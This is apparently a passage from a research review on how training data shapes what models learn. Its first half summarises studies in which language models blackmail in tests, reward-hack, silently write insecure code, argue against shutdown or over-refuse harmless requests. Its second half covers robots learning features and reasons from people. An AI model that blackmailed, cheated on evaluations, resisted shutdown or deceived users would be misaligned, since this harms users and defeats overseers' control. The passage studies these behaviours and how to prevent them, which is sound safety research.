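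Training on scenarios close to the tests also made the test scores less informative. It lowered the rate of misaligned choices in the tests but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

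### Changing the starting point with documents

If a model falls back on stories about AI, developers can train it on different ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AI systems behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

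OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that choose well in fictional scenarios. The model did better on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. But in most chat tests, it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about AI systems that choose badly. In tests where the models acted on their own, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

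The difference in documents may matter more than the difference in later training. Anthropic's corpus explained a whole constitution in many formats, while OpenAI's described single choices. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards, so its model saw no demonstrations that might have brought out the character in the documents. But Anthropic's models also had only generic chat data, taken from a production mix, between the documents and the blackmail test.

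### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues found that "the reasons matter more than the actions". The assistant declined the temptation in every transcript of both near-test datasets, yet one dataset worked far better than the other. Quantity does not explain the difference, because a check on some of the datasets with exactly 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results.

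But the two datasets differed in more than reasons. The better one contained new replies, written under an instruction that also called for transparency and deference. In a published sample, the assistant plans to document the situation, object openly to an unfair performance measure and go through proper channels. These actions show the model what to do instead of cheating. The weaker dataset also contained reasons. In its published sample, the assistant puts the safety of ships above speed and rejects sabotage because sabotage would compromise its integrity.

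The 19% result is even harder to explain by the mere presence of reasons, because advice about a dilemma consists largely of explanation and the first drafts already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. Rewriting can change a reply's recommendation, tone, length and the considerations it mentions, as well as the quality of its reasoning. The ablation shows that better replies teach much more than mediocre ones, but not which of these improvements matters.

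Anthropic also built the training data, the models and most of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations may get different results, that they lack systematic evidence on larger models, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

A cleaner comparison would keep the prompt, the decision, the recommended actions, the writer and the length of the reply fixed, and change only the explanation. The different versions could give no explanation, the intended reason, an irrelevant remark of the same length, or a bad reason for the same decision, such as declining to blackmail Kyle because he could trace the email. If the bad reason worked as well as the intended one, the content of the reason would not matter, but if the model trained on the bad reason declined only when someone could trace the email,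 the content would matter a great deal. The comparison would also need several training runs per version and tests that somebody else designed.

Demonstrations may still be ambiguous even when they include the intended reason. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that demonstrations, and documents that explain norms, contain no evidence about conduct that nobody notices. A character who always declines and one who declines only when someone might find out could produce the same transcripts, including the same ethical explanations, because others see the explanations too.

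### Smaller tests of stated reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to the clean comparison with a deliberately trivial behaviour. They wanted Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to put every answer in a box. They fine-tuned it on mathematics problems with boxed final answers and then asked it about other things, such as gifts. The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the filler sentences, where it gives the range across the sentences they tried.

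| What came with each boxed answer in training | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same sentence, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| A filler sentence that does not mention boxes | 21.5% to 62.5% |

Some of this is easy to explain, because boxing the answer is the natural way to continue once the model has written that it always does so. Moving the sentence to different positions in the reply did not prevent the transfer. But the filler sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems" also produced boxes in 62.5% of answers, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Without the filler comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the reason.

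The successful sentence also gives the scope of the rule but no reason for boxing an answer. The equivalent for the robot arm would be "I always lift the larger box", which would settle the choice between size and colour without mentioning toys. So the experiment shows that stating a rule inside a demonstration can determine how far the behaviour spreads, but it is weaker evidence that giving a reason for the behaviour can do the same.

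Two further experiments used fuller explanations. One trained the model to care about animal welfare, and the other trained it to argue against being shut down. In both, training on replies that gave the specific reasons for the behaviour strengthened it more than training on replies that gave ordinary practical reasons instead. But the judges scored how much concern or self-preservation a model expressed, and swapping the reasons removed much of that expression from the training text. The experiments therefore partly measured whether the model had learned to repeat such expressions. The shutdown result also shows that explanations can strengthen bad behaviour.

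Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that contained the same five rules but justified them differently. The rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. The first version gave no reason for the rules, the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, a commitment to America. For example, this third version said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

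The three models differed little on tests of honesty and misalignment. After reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, all three were about equally harmful and made arguments for bypassing the rule against harm about equally often.

There was only one training run per constitution, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason not to help with violence. All three models had also practised reasoning about their rules during training, so the experiment did not compare demonstrations with and without reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues note that Li and colleagues, also in 2026, found that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules as an excuse to break them if they had learned the values behind those rules. Together, these results do not replicate the large drop in *Teaching Claude Why*. They make it plausible that a good explanation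 can help, but they show that adding just any reason is not enough.

### Reasons in demonstrations of ordinary tasks

Reasons can also help a model learn a skill, where success is easier to measure. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) trained models on recordings of a stronger model completing long computer tasks. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 7.3% of the time before this training, 35.1% after learning from the actions alone, and 48.2% when the recordings also included a short summary of the stronger model's reasoning before each action. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.5%, 44.4% and 59.1%. Most of the improvement came from the actions, and the summaries added about 13 and 15 percentage points respectively.

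*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that explanations in the training data help considerably on some difficult tasks, but help less on simple ones and can even distract the model. In safety training, *R1-ACT* (2025) found that bare refusals made a reasoning model safer but damaged its ability to reason. Refusals with a fixed reasoning structure preserved that ability, but the model then refused too many harmless requests. Adding just 100 harmless examples largely corrected this by showing the model when not to refuse, which the reasoning had not done.

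A model can also lose what it learned from demonstrations when it is trained further. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of a model that Li and colleagues had trained to behave less selfishly. One was trained on demonstrations alone, and the other was first trained on documents explaining the intended outlook. They then trained both on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the first had lost 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the effects of demonstrations may last longer when the model is first trained on an explanation.

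### Bad code and a bad character

A narrow demonstration can also change behaviour that it does not show. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers to programming requests in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

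Training on either of two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. The flaws in the code therefore cannot alone explain why the models misbehaved elsewhere. A helpful assistant would supply flawed code for a class, but deceiving a user who wanted working code is something a malicious assistant would do.

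Bayes' rule shows why the request matters so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 5% of the time. Each unrequested example then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{insecure code}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{insecure code}\mid\text{well-meaning})} = \frac{0.50}{0.05} = 10$$

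and three examples bring the odds to about even. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants supply it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1, and no number of examples changes the odds. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the calculation matches the pattern of the controls.

A model could also fit the data by learning the narrower rule of writing flawed code and behaving well otherwise, but it often does not. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) argues that this is because pretraining has made the broad character easier to learn than the narrower rule.

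The broad change does not always happen. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics, its rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, but severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero. Their training also penalised the model for complying when the request was in plain words, which gave evidence against a generally malicious character. This contrast cannot fully explain the result, because severe misalignment also stayed near zero after training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks and included no such contrast. Both kinds of training made the model take harmful actions more often in agentic tests, but the increase was slight after training on cheating.

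Good behaviour can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the areas used for training. Because they used reinforcement learning, their result does not show that demonstrations would have the same effect.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

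Inoculation prompting is a training method based on the lesson of the educational control. Developers sometimes have to use data that contain behaviour they don't want, such as programs that cheat to pass tests. They add a request for that behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the request out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in 2025 in work on emergent misalignment from reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

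The instruction brings the ratio in the Bayesian calculation close to 1, because a well-meaning assistant would also write a cheating program on request. The example therefore no longer suggests a dishonest character. But the data still teach the model how to cheat, and nothing in them discourages it from cheating when someone asks.

The same reasoning can work in the other direction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on well-behaved replies to a prompt describing an assistant that stops at nothing to reach its goals. This reduced misaligned choices more than training on the same kind of reply without the prompt. If a principled assistant declines a temptation 95% of the time and a merely obedient one declines 90% of the time, seeing the assistant decline multiplies the odds that it is principled rather than obedient by only 1.06. If the ruthless prompt lowers those rates to 90% and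 30%, the same reply multiplies the odds by 3.

An inoculating prompt and a document with a similar message are not interchangeable. It seems to matter that the prompt's instruction is next to the example. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and this did not prevent emergent misalignment once the models learned to hack. A general statement that cheating is fine may not make a particular piece of cheating look like obedience.

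### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder to describe as a choice between characters. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student also came to like owls. Harmful traits could transfer in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the sequences did not contain a message that any reader could decode.

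A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta$, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, its weights change by

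$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the prompts are about, the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, and they move closer unless the trait has no effect on the outputs. If $\delta$ came from a gradient step towards liking owls, the student's step increases its liking for owls or leaves it unchanged. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so copying the same numbers may not move it in that direction.

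Bayes' rule over characters that a person could name would not predict this, because a person who reads the numbers learns nothing about owls. If a student started from the same weights as the teacher, the easiest way for it to reproduce the numbers is to also adopt a small part of everything that made the teacher different. So when another copy of the same model wrote the demonstrations, developers need to know how that copy was trained, as well as check each demonstration for bad content.

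A different model could serve as the teacher, but the student may then lose more of its other abilities. In experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, de la Fuente and Conmy compared explanations the student wrote itself with ones from two outside models, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5. On GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, the original student scored about 73%. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own explanations and 57% to 60% after training on those of the outside models. However, GPT-4.1's explanations instilled the intended traits more strongly than the student's own. Explanations from a third teacher, a larger model from the student's own family, preserved the GPQA score about as well as the student's own, but hidden traits might be most likely to pass from teacher to student when the two models are closely related.

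## Asking people directly about features

A robot could find out whether a person cares about a box's size or its colour by asking her. Bobu and Peng argue that robots should do this before they learn any particular task. They reason that people demonstrate to show how to do a task, so a demonstration conveys what matters only indirectly. This is slightly too strong, because Ho and colleagues found that people change their demonstrations when they know someone is learning from them, but most demonstrators are just doing the task.

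The next premise is that people can supply the missing information. Bobu and Peng consider them best placed to explain which aspects of a task matter, because they will judge whether the robot does well. That doesn't quite follow, since people can judge a result without knowing which aspects of it shaped their judgment. The last premise is that a robot can reuse what it learns this way. It can use a feature for closeness to a laptop when it carries a mug, waters a plant or wipes the table, whereas a demonstration of carrying a mug teaches it only about carrying mugs.

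A robot could show a person many states and have her rate each one for a feature, but Bobu and Peng point out that this is a lot of work and that people are notoriously imprecise with such numbers. In the alternatives below, the person makes easier judgements. These still take effort, and Bobu and colleagues conclude from a review of over 100 papers that aligning the robot's features more closely with the person's always requires more human effort.

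### Naming the feature behind a choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a question to the ordinary comparison. The person chooses between two trajectories, and then says which feature was most responsible for her preference. She picks it from the features in the robot's reward function, which is a weighted sum. The learner assumes that she will tend to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

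$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,|w_f\,\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,|w_i\,\Delta_i|}}$$

Here $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the trajectories in that feature, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she answers. (Basu and colleagues use this version to estimate people's reliability. Their main formula leaves the sign of the weight in place, so it predicts that people will rarely name a feature they dislike.)

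Suppose a person chooses between a large red box and a small blue one, and the learner is unsure whether her reward puts a weight of 2 on size or on redness. Her choice gives the learner 0 bits of information about which feature she cares about. If she is then asked which feature mattered more, with $\beta = 1$ she will name size with probability 88% if she cares about size and 12% if she cares about redness, so her answer gives 0.47 bits. A comparison between a large blue box and a small red one would give the same amount, but someone would have to find those boxes first.

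A person asked about features can only name ones the robot already has. If she rejected a box because it was torn, and the list contains only size and colour, she has no correct answer. Basu and colleagues let people say "I don't know", but they interpret this as a sign that the listed features contributed about equally, and the learner ignores the answer. People would also say "I don't know" if the feature that mattered to them were missing from the list.

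Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving preferences with seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, the added question improved all four measures of accuracy when the simulated user never made mistakes. The effect was largest on the probability the learner gave to the true weights and much smaller, though still statistically significant, on how well the car drove. In a laboratory study, people preferred training the robot with the added question, and they preferred the driving style it learned that way.

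Basu and colleagues were surprised to find in a small pilot study that people compared trajectories more consistently when they also had to name a feature. The estimated reliability rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two trajectories whose returns differ by 0.5, that means choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Participants agreed that naming features had helped them compare. However, the algorithm also selected different pairs, which differed in only a few features and may have been easier to compare.

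### Showing a feature by moving the robot

A feature trace lets a person teach the robot a feature that is not on its list. In the example from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot carries a mug over a laptop and the person wants it to keep the mug away. She places the gripper directly above the laptop and leads it outwards, so that closeness to the laptop falls steadily. If $\phi$ is the new feature and $s_0, \dots, s_n$ are the recorded states, the trace says that

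$$\phi(s_0) \ge \phi(s_1) \ge \dots \ge \phi(s_n), \qquad \phi(s_0)\approx 1,\quad \phi(s_n)\approx 0$$

Every earlier state should therefore score at least as high as every later one. A trace of 50 states gives 1,225 such pairs, and the cross-entropy loss that fits a reward model to comparisons can also fit a network for $\phi$ to these pairs. Because the pairs all follow from a single ranking, they give the robot less information than 1,225 independent comparisons would, but the person only had to move the arm once.

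One trace is usually not enough. If the person lifts the mug straight up from the laptop, its height rises as its closeness to the laptop falls, so the network could learn height instead. This is the same kind of confusion as between size and colour, but within a single feature. She can prevent it by leading the arm away in several directions. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* suggests that the robot could also help by training several networks on the traces so far and asking for a new trace from a state where their outputs differ.

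The assumption about the start and end values is sometimes too strict. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes that a person might want to start in a state where the feature is only half expressed. A trace also needs a feature that changes when the arm moves, as distance and tilt do. A person couldn't trace damage to a box, because no movement of the arm will gradually repair a tear.

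According to the review by Bobu and colleagues, rewards built on features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of rewards learned from raw observations. But when the taught features were noisy, the error was about the same as with raw observations.

### Judging which attempts are alike

Some people may find it easier to say that two attempts are alike than to say in what respect. In 2023, Bobu, Liu and colleagues proposed a method called SIRL that learns a representation from such judgements. The person sees three trajectories and says which two are more similar. The network should then place those two close together and the third further away. Tian and colleagues give a formula for this kind of judgement, which is the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of returns:

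$$P(B \text{ is more like } A \text{ than } C \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(A,B)}}{e^{-d(A,B)} + e^{-d(A,C)}}$$

Let $A$ be a clip of the arm lifting a large red box, $B$ a large blue one and $C$ a small red one. A network that encodes size and colour equally puts $B$ and $C$ at the same distance from $A$, so the predicted probability that the person will say $B$ is more like $A$ is 50%. If the person does say this, training reduces the distance due to colour and increases the distance due to size. When $B$ is at distance 0 from $A$ and $C$ is at distance 2, the probability is 88%.

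Bobu and colleagues report that embeddings learned with this kind of supervision were usually better aligned with people's features than raw observations or an embedding learned without people. They scored low when there were too few judgements. A person may also group the two red boxes together because she notices colour first, even though she doesn't care about it when choosing a box for toys. That grouping is useful to a robot that will do many tasks, since colour may matter later, but it points a robot with only this task to the wrong feature.

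### Markers and words

CIVIL, a method Dai and colleagues tested on a coffee-making robot, collects information about features while a person demonstrates the task. The person sticks small printed tags on the objects that matter and says things like "pick up the cup" while moving the robot's arm. Training uses the tags and the words in different ways.

A camera tracks the position of each tag, and part of the robot's representation has to reproduce those positions. A segmentation model (a vision network that finds the objects named in a phrase) draws a box around each object the person mentions. The software blacks out everything outside the boxes, and the policy learns from these masked images. No one will name objects when the robot works alone, so a second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images.

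During training in simulation, the robot saw a red block only on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked the block up from the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. For tests on a real robot, Dai and colleagues added misleading clues to the demonstrations. For example, there was always a tomato can near the pan when the demonstrator stirred vegetables and a sauce bottle near it when she scooped meat. CIVIL did better than both rival methods on all four tasks.

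One of the competing methods also received images of the relevant object, but it succeeded in less than 15% of attempts. Its input still included the whole scene, so it could learn from the clutter. It also had to keep finding the object throughout the task, which often failed once the gripper touched the object. Telling a robot which object matters is evidently not enough if the policy can still use the others.

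Tagging objects takes time that a person could spend giving more demonstrations. Dai and colleagues therefore gave 10 people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with tags and words and once without. The participants gave about 9 demonstrations with tags and words and 11 without. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each method on seven minutes of data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of the tests and ordinary cloning in about 40%.

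This is the best evidence here that information about features can be worth the time people spend providing it, because both methods used the same amount of human time. Causal confusion may not explain the whole difference. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Clutter may have caused the extra failures, or 15 demonstrations may have been too few to learn a precise grasp from unmasked images. Eight of the 10 participants had also interacted with robots before.

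### Learning from what people leave out

Peng and colleagues combine questions about features with an inference from what the person does not mention. Their main example is choosing mushrooms. A person says which of two mushrooms she prefers, and then which of the two has the better colour, the better smell and so on. The reward is a sum of separate scores for the features, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each feature as well as to the whole mushroom. Training minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

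$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mushrooms}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms are the usual cross-entropy loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$ sums it over all the features. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked best. The feature questions allow only two answers, so someone who doesn't care about colour has to pick one or leave the question blank.

The person therefore also describes in her own words which features mattered for her choice. Peng and colleagues infer that the features she leaves out did not matter. From each comparison, they create new comparisons in which the two mushrooms swap the omitted features, and they keep her original preference as the label.

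In their smallest case, each mushroom has two features, and the first might be how poisonous it is. The person prefers $(0,1)$ to $(10,2)$ and says that the first feature decided it. Swapping the second feature produces a new comparison, in which $(0,2)$ should be preferable to $(10,1)$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two comparisons require

$$10w_1 + w_2 < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2 > 10w_1$$

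Without the second inequality, the learner could infer that she likes poison, with a weight of 1, and strongly dislikes the other feature, with a weight of −20. The new comparison rules this out. Together, the inequalities mean that $w_1$ is negative and that $|w_2| < 10|w_1|$.

They don't require $w_2$ to be zero. Weights of −1 and 5 satisfy both, so she could care a good deal about the second feature and still have named only the poison. But training minimises a loss rather than just satisfying inequalities:

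$$-\log\sigma(-10w_1 - w_2) - \log\sigma(-10w_1 + w_2)$$

For any given $w_1$, this is lowest when $w_2 = 0$, because changing the sign of $w_2$ only swaps the two terms. The created comparison can therefore be labeled correctly and still teach the learner to give a minor consideration no weight. The learner would need other comparisons, where that consideration decides the choice, to correct this error.

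The number of new comparisons grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. If $k$ of them differ between the two mushrooms, there are $2^k - 1$ ways to swap one or more of them. With six features, one answer from a person who mentions only one can yield 32 comparisons, including the original. If all six matter to her, no features can be swapped and her answer yields only the original comparison.

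### Mushrooms, flights and effort

Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six features, each with three possible values. Simulated users cared about one, three or all six features. The full method learned accurate rewards from the fewest comparisons, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The feature questions alone and the swaps alone fell in between. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of possible swaps.

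A second test used descriptions of flight preferences written by real people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. On average across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than ordinary comparisons.

In the user study, 36 people answered 30 mushroom questions each, in three groups of 12. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third also described which features mattered. The third group's answers trained the best rewards. The second group found the task harder and more frustrating than the first group did, and took longer. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures.

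With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort. Oddly, the third group reported less trouble than the second, even though the paper says it did everything the second group did and also wrote descriptions. This may be partly because each group had different people.

The study also cannot test whether people leave out only the features they don't care about. The researchers gave participants a reward function instead of asking for their own preferences, and taught them to calculate scores from it, so participants could see which features had no weight. Under those conditions, leaving a feature out means it doesn't matter.

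### When silence and simple sums mislead

People may also leave a feature out because they take it for granted or because both options are equally good in that respect. If neither mushroom is rotten, nobody will mention rot. Peng and colleagues guard against misreading such omissions by swapping only the values that appear in the comparison, so when neither mushroom is rotten, the swap changes nothing. If they had assumed that an unmentioned feature never matters and filled in any value for it, the learner would have learned to ignore rot.

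CIVIL is riskier because it blacks out whatever the person doesn't mention. In one simulated task, the robot had to open a drawer if a light was on and move a sliding door if it was off. If the demonstrator had named only the drawer and the door, the light would have disappeared from the training images, and the policy could not have learned when to do each. An expert specified the relevant objects in these simulations, so the good results from 2025 don't show what happens when someone forgets one.

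*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* also models reward as a sum of separate scores, which doesn't fit many preferences. Suppose a person prefers a full, upright mug to an empty, tilted one, and says the reason is the coffee. Swapping the tilt between the two mugs implies that she would also prefer a full, tilted mug to an empty, upright one, but the coffee would run out. Tilt matters to her only when the mug is full, and adding a score for tilt to a score for coffee can't express that. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs preferences that break down into features, and give as an exception someone who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

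This objection also applies to the weighted sums of Basu and colleagues, but not to every way of asking about features. CIVIL uses the person's input only to decide what the policy looks at, and the network can combine that information in any way. In the task with the light, where the right action depended on an interaction of this kind, CIVIL succeeded after 40 demonstrations. Ordinary cloning also did surprisingly well there, so the task shows little advantage from the tags and words.

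### Learning features from comparisons alone

Tian and colleagues cast doubt on whether people need to answer questions about features. Their method, RAPL, uses ordinary preference rankings to train the representation rather than the reward. The reward only measures how well a new attempt matches a good video. From each ranking of three videos, the network learns to place the best one closer to the middle one than to the worst, as measured by the distance formula above.

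In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects to a goal together rather than one at a time. Policies trained with the RAPL reward succeeded about 70% of the time when the reward was learned from 150 rankings by a simulated person, and about 45% of the time with only 25 rankings. Policies trained by standard preference learning from the same 150 rankings succeeded about 10% of the time or less, and improved only slightly with 300. A map of what each network responded to showed that the standard one relied partly on the robot's arm and the background, while the RAPL network responded mainly to the objects and the goal.

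Besides the rankings, RAPL had the advantage of a reward that drew on 10 expert videos, which standard preference learning did not have. But Tian and colleagues gave the same videos and matching procedure to several networks that had not learned from the rankings, and these also stayed at around 10% or below, so the rankings must have contributed a great deal.

A person judged whether each attempt by a real robot matched her preferences. The table gives the share that did, over 15 arrangements of the objects.

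| Task | Before training on preferences | Standard method, 20 rankings | Standard method, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pick up a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the cup and fork results mainly suggest that RAPL needs about a third as many rankings as the standard method.

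These results weaken the claim that robots need a separate kind of input to learn what matters. But the comparisons are still ambiguous. RAPL needs more varied videos to resolve the ambiguity, while a person can resolve it without new videos by naming the feature.

### Features people cannot name

RAPL has the advantage when a person knows what she likes but can't say why. Dai and colleagues mention visual cues that people use without noticing, and constraints on movement that are hard to describe. A tag can mark where a person wants the robot to grip a cup, which is easier than describing the place in words. In their 2025 study, participants rated the tags and spoken instructions as intuitive, but a cup and a coffee machine are easy to name and point at, unlike a preference for a relaxed driving style.

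Even when people find the right words, the robot has to connect them to what it perceives. Peng and colleagues assume that it can, but say this is difficult in practice because descriptions are ambiguous. They also doubt that their swaps would carry over easily to text, where nobody can swap the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else. Much of what distinguishes two chatbot answers may have no short name, which would explain why Wojtowicz and colleagues' named dimensions covered so little of the variation between answers.

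### Whether large pretrained models make the questions unnecessary

A model trained on enough images and text probably has features for size, colour and damage before anyone teaches it a task. That would remove much of the need for feature traces, which build missing features, but results so far are less encouraging. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, networks trained on large collections of photographs or videos did badly until they learned from the person's rankings. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and it did significantly worse than CIVIL in the simulated tasks. It worked so poorly in early tests on the real robot that they replaced it with another method that uses language.

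These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Dai and colleagues suspect that CLIP performed poorly in simulation because it was trained on real photographs. Current models might do much better. However, even a model with a feature for size needs other information to infer that this person wants the large box. It might infer this from the fact that the box is for toys, since size usually matters more than colour for storage. General knowledge helps less when people's preferences differ, as they do about whether a robot should carry coffee quickly or carefully.

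Pretrained models may further reduce the effort of asking. CIVIL uses one model to transcribe the person's speech and another to find the objects she mentions. In the flight experiment, GPT-4 turned the person's description into a list of features, so she did not have to go through all eight features herself.

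## Asking people for reasons

A person who chooses a large red box over a small blue one can usually say why. If she says "because it is larger", she explains that she chose by size rather than color, which no number of comparisons between those two boxes could show. She can give her reason, or rationale, in her own words, so nobody has to write a list of features for her to choose from. However, the learner has to connect the word "larger" to the right property of the recorded trajectory. Otherwise, it could take "larger" to mean "redder".

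### How ReCouPLe uses a reason

Hwang and colleagues, who introduced the toy box example, built ReCouPLe, a method that learns from comparisons with a reason attached. It represents sentences and trajectories as vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. T5, a language model that stays fixed during training, turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A new network turns each step of a trajectory into a vector and adds these up to get $\phi(\tau)$. The reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results.

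ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. Training computes the usual Bradley-Terry loss from $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the part along the reason has to explain the preference. A second term penalises any difference in $r_{\perp}$ between the two trajectories, so that $r_{\perp}$ can't explain the preference instead. A third term limits the share of the total reward that $r_{\parallel}$ can take up, because otherwise the network could put the whole reward in the direction of the reason. Hwang and colleagues recommend a looser version when people have many different reasons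 for their choices. It lets $r_{\perp}$ differ as long as $r_{\parallel}$ differs more.

A constructed example shows what this rules out. Suppose each vector has two entries, $(x, y)$, and the reason "the cube is larger" points along $x$. The system learns to pick up cubes, with reward $0.8x + 0.6y$, and to place them in a bin, with reward $0.8x - 0.6y$. The larger cube is always red in the picking data and always blue in the placing data. A learner without reasons can set $y$ to 1 for red and −1 for blue and ignore $x$. It gets every training comparison right in both tasks without using size.

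ReCouPLe rules out this solution. The loss on $r_{\parallel}$ requires $x$ to be higher for the red cube in picking and for the blue cube in placing, so $x$ cannot stand for colour alone. The penalty on $r_{\perp}$ requires $y$ to be the same for both cubes, so $y$ cannot stand for colour either. Setting $x$ to the size of the cube satisfies both requirements.

### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The larger cube was red when the arm had to pick or pull it and blue when the arm had to push or place it. The learner received 1,000 comparisons per task, or 500 when it worked from camera images. For the test, the researchers swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy on picking, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 0.5.

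| Method | Two tasks | Four tasks | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, picking task only | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons, all tasks together | 0.600 | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.533 |
| A simpler use of reasons | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.807 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.960 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.433 | 0.960 |

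Every method scored at least 0.94 with the training colours (first column), so ordinary validation would not have revealed the differences. The scores of 0.167 are far below chance, which suggests that those models relied mostly on colour.

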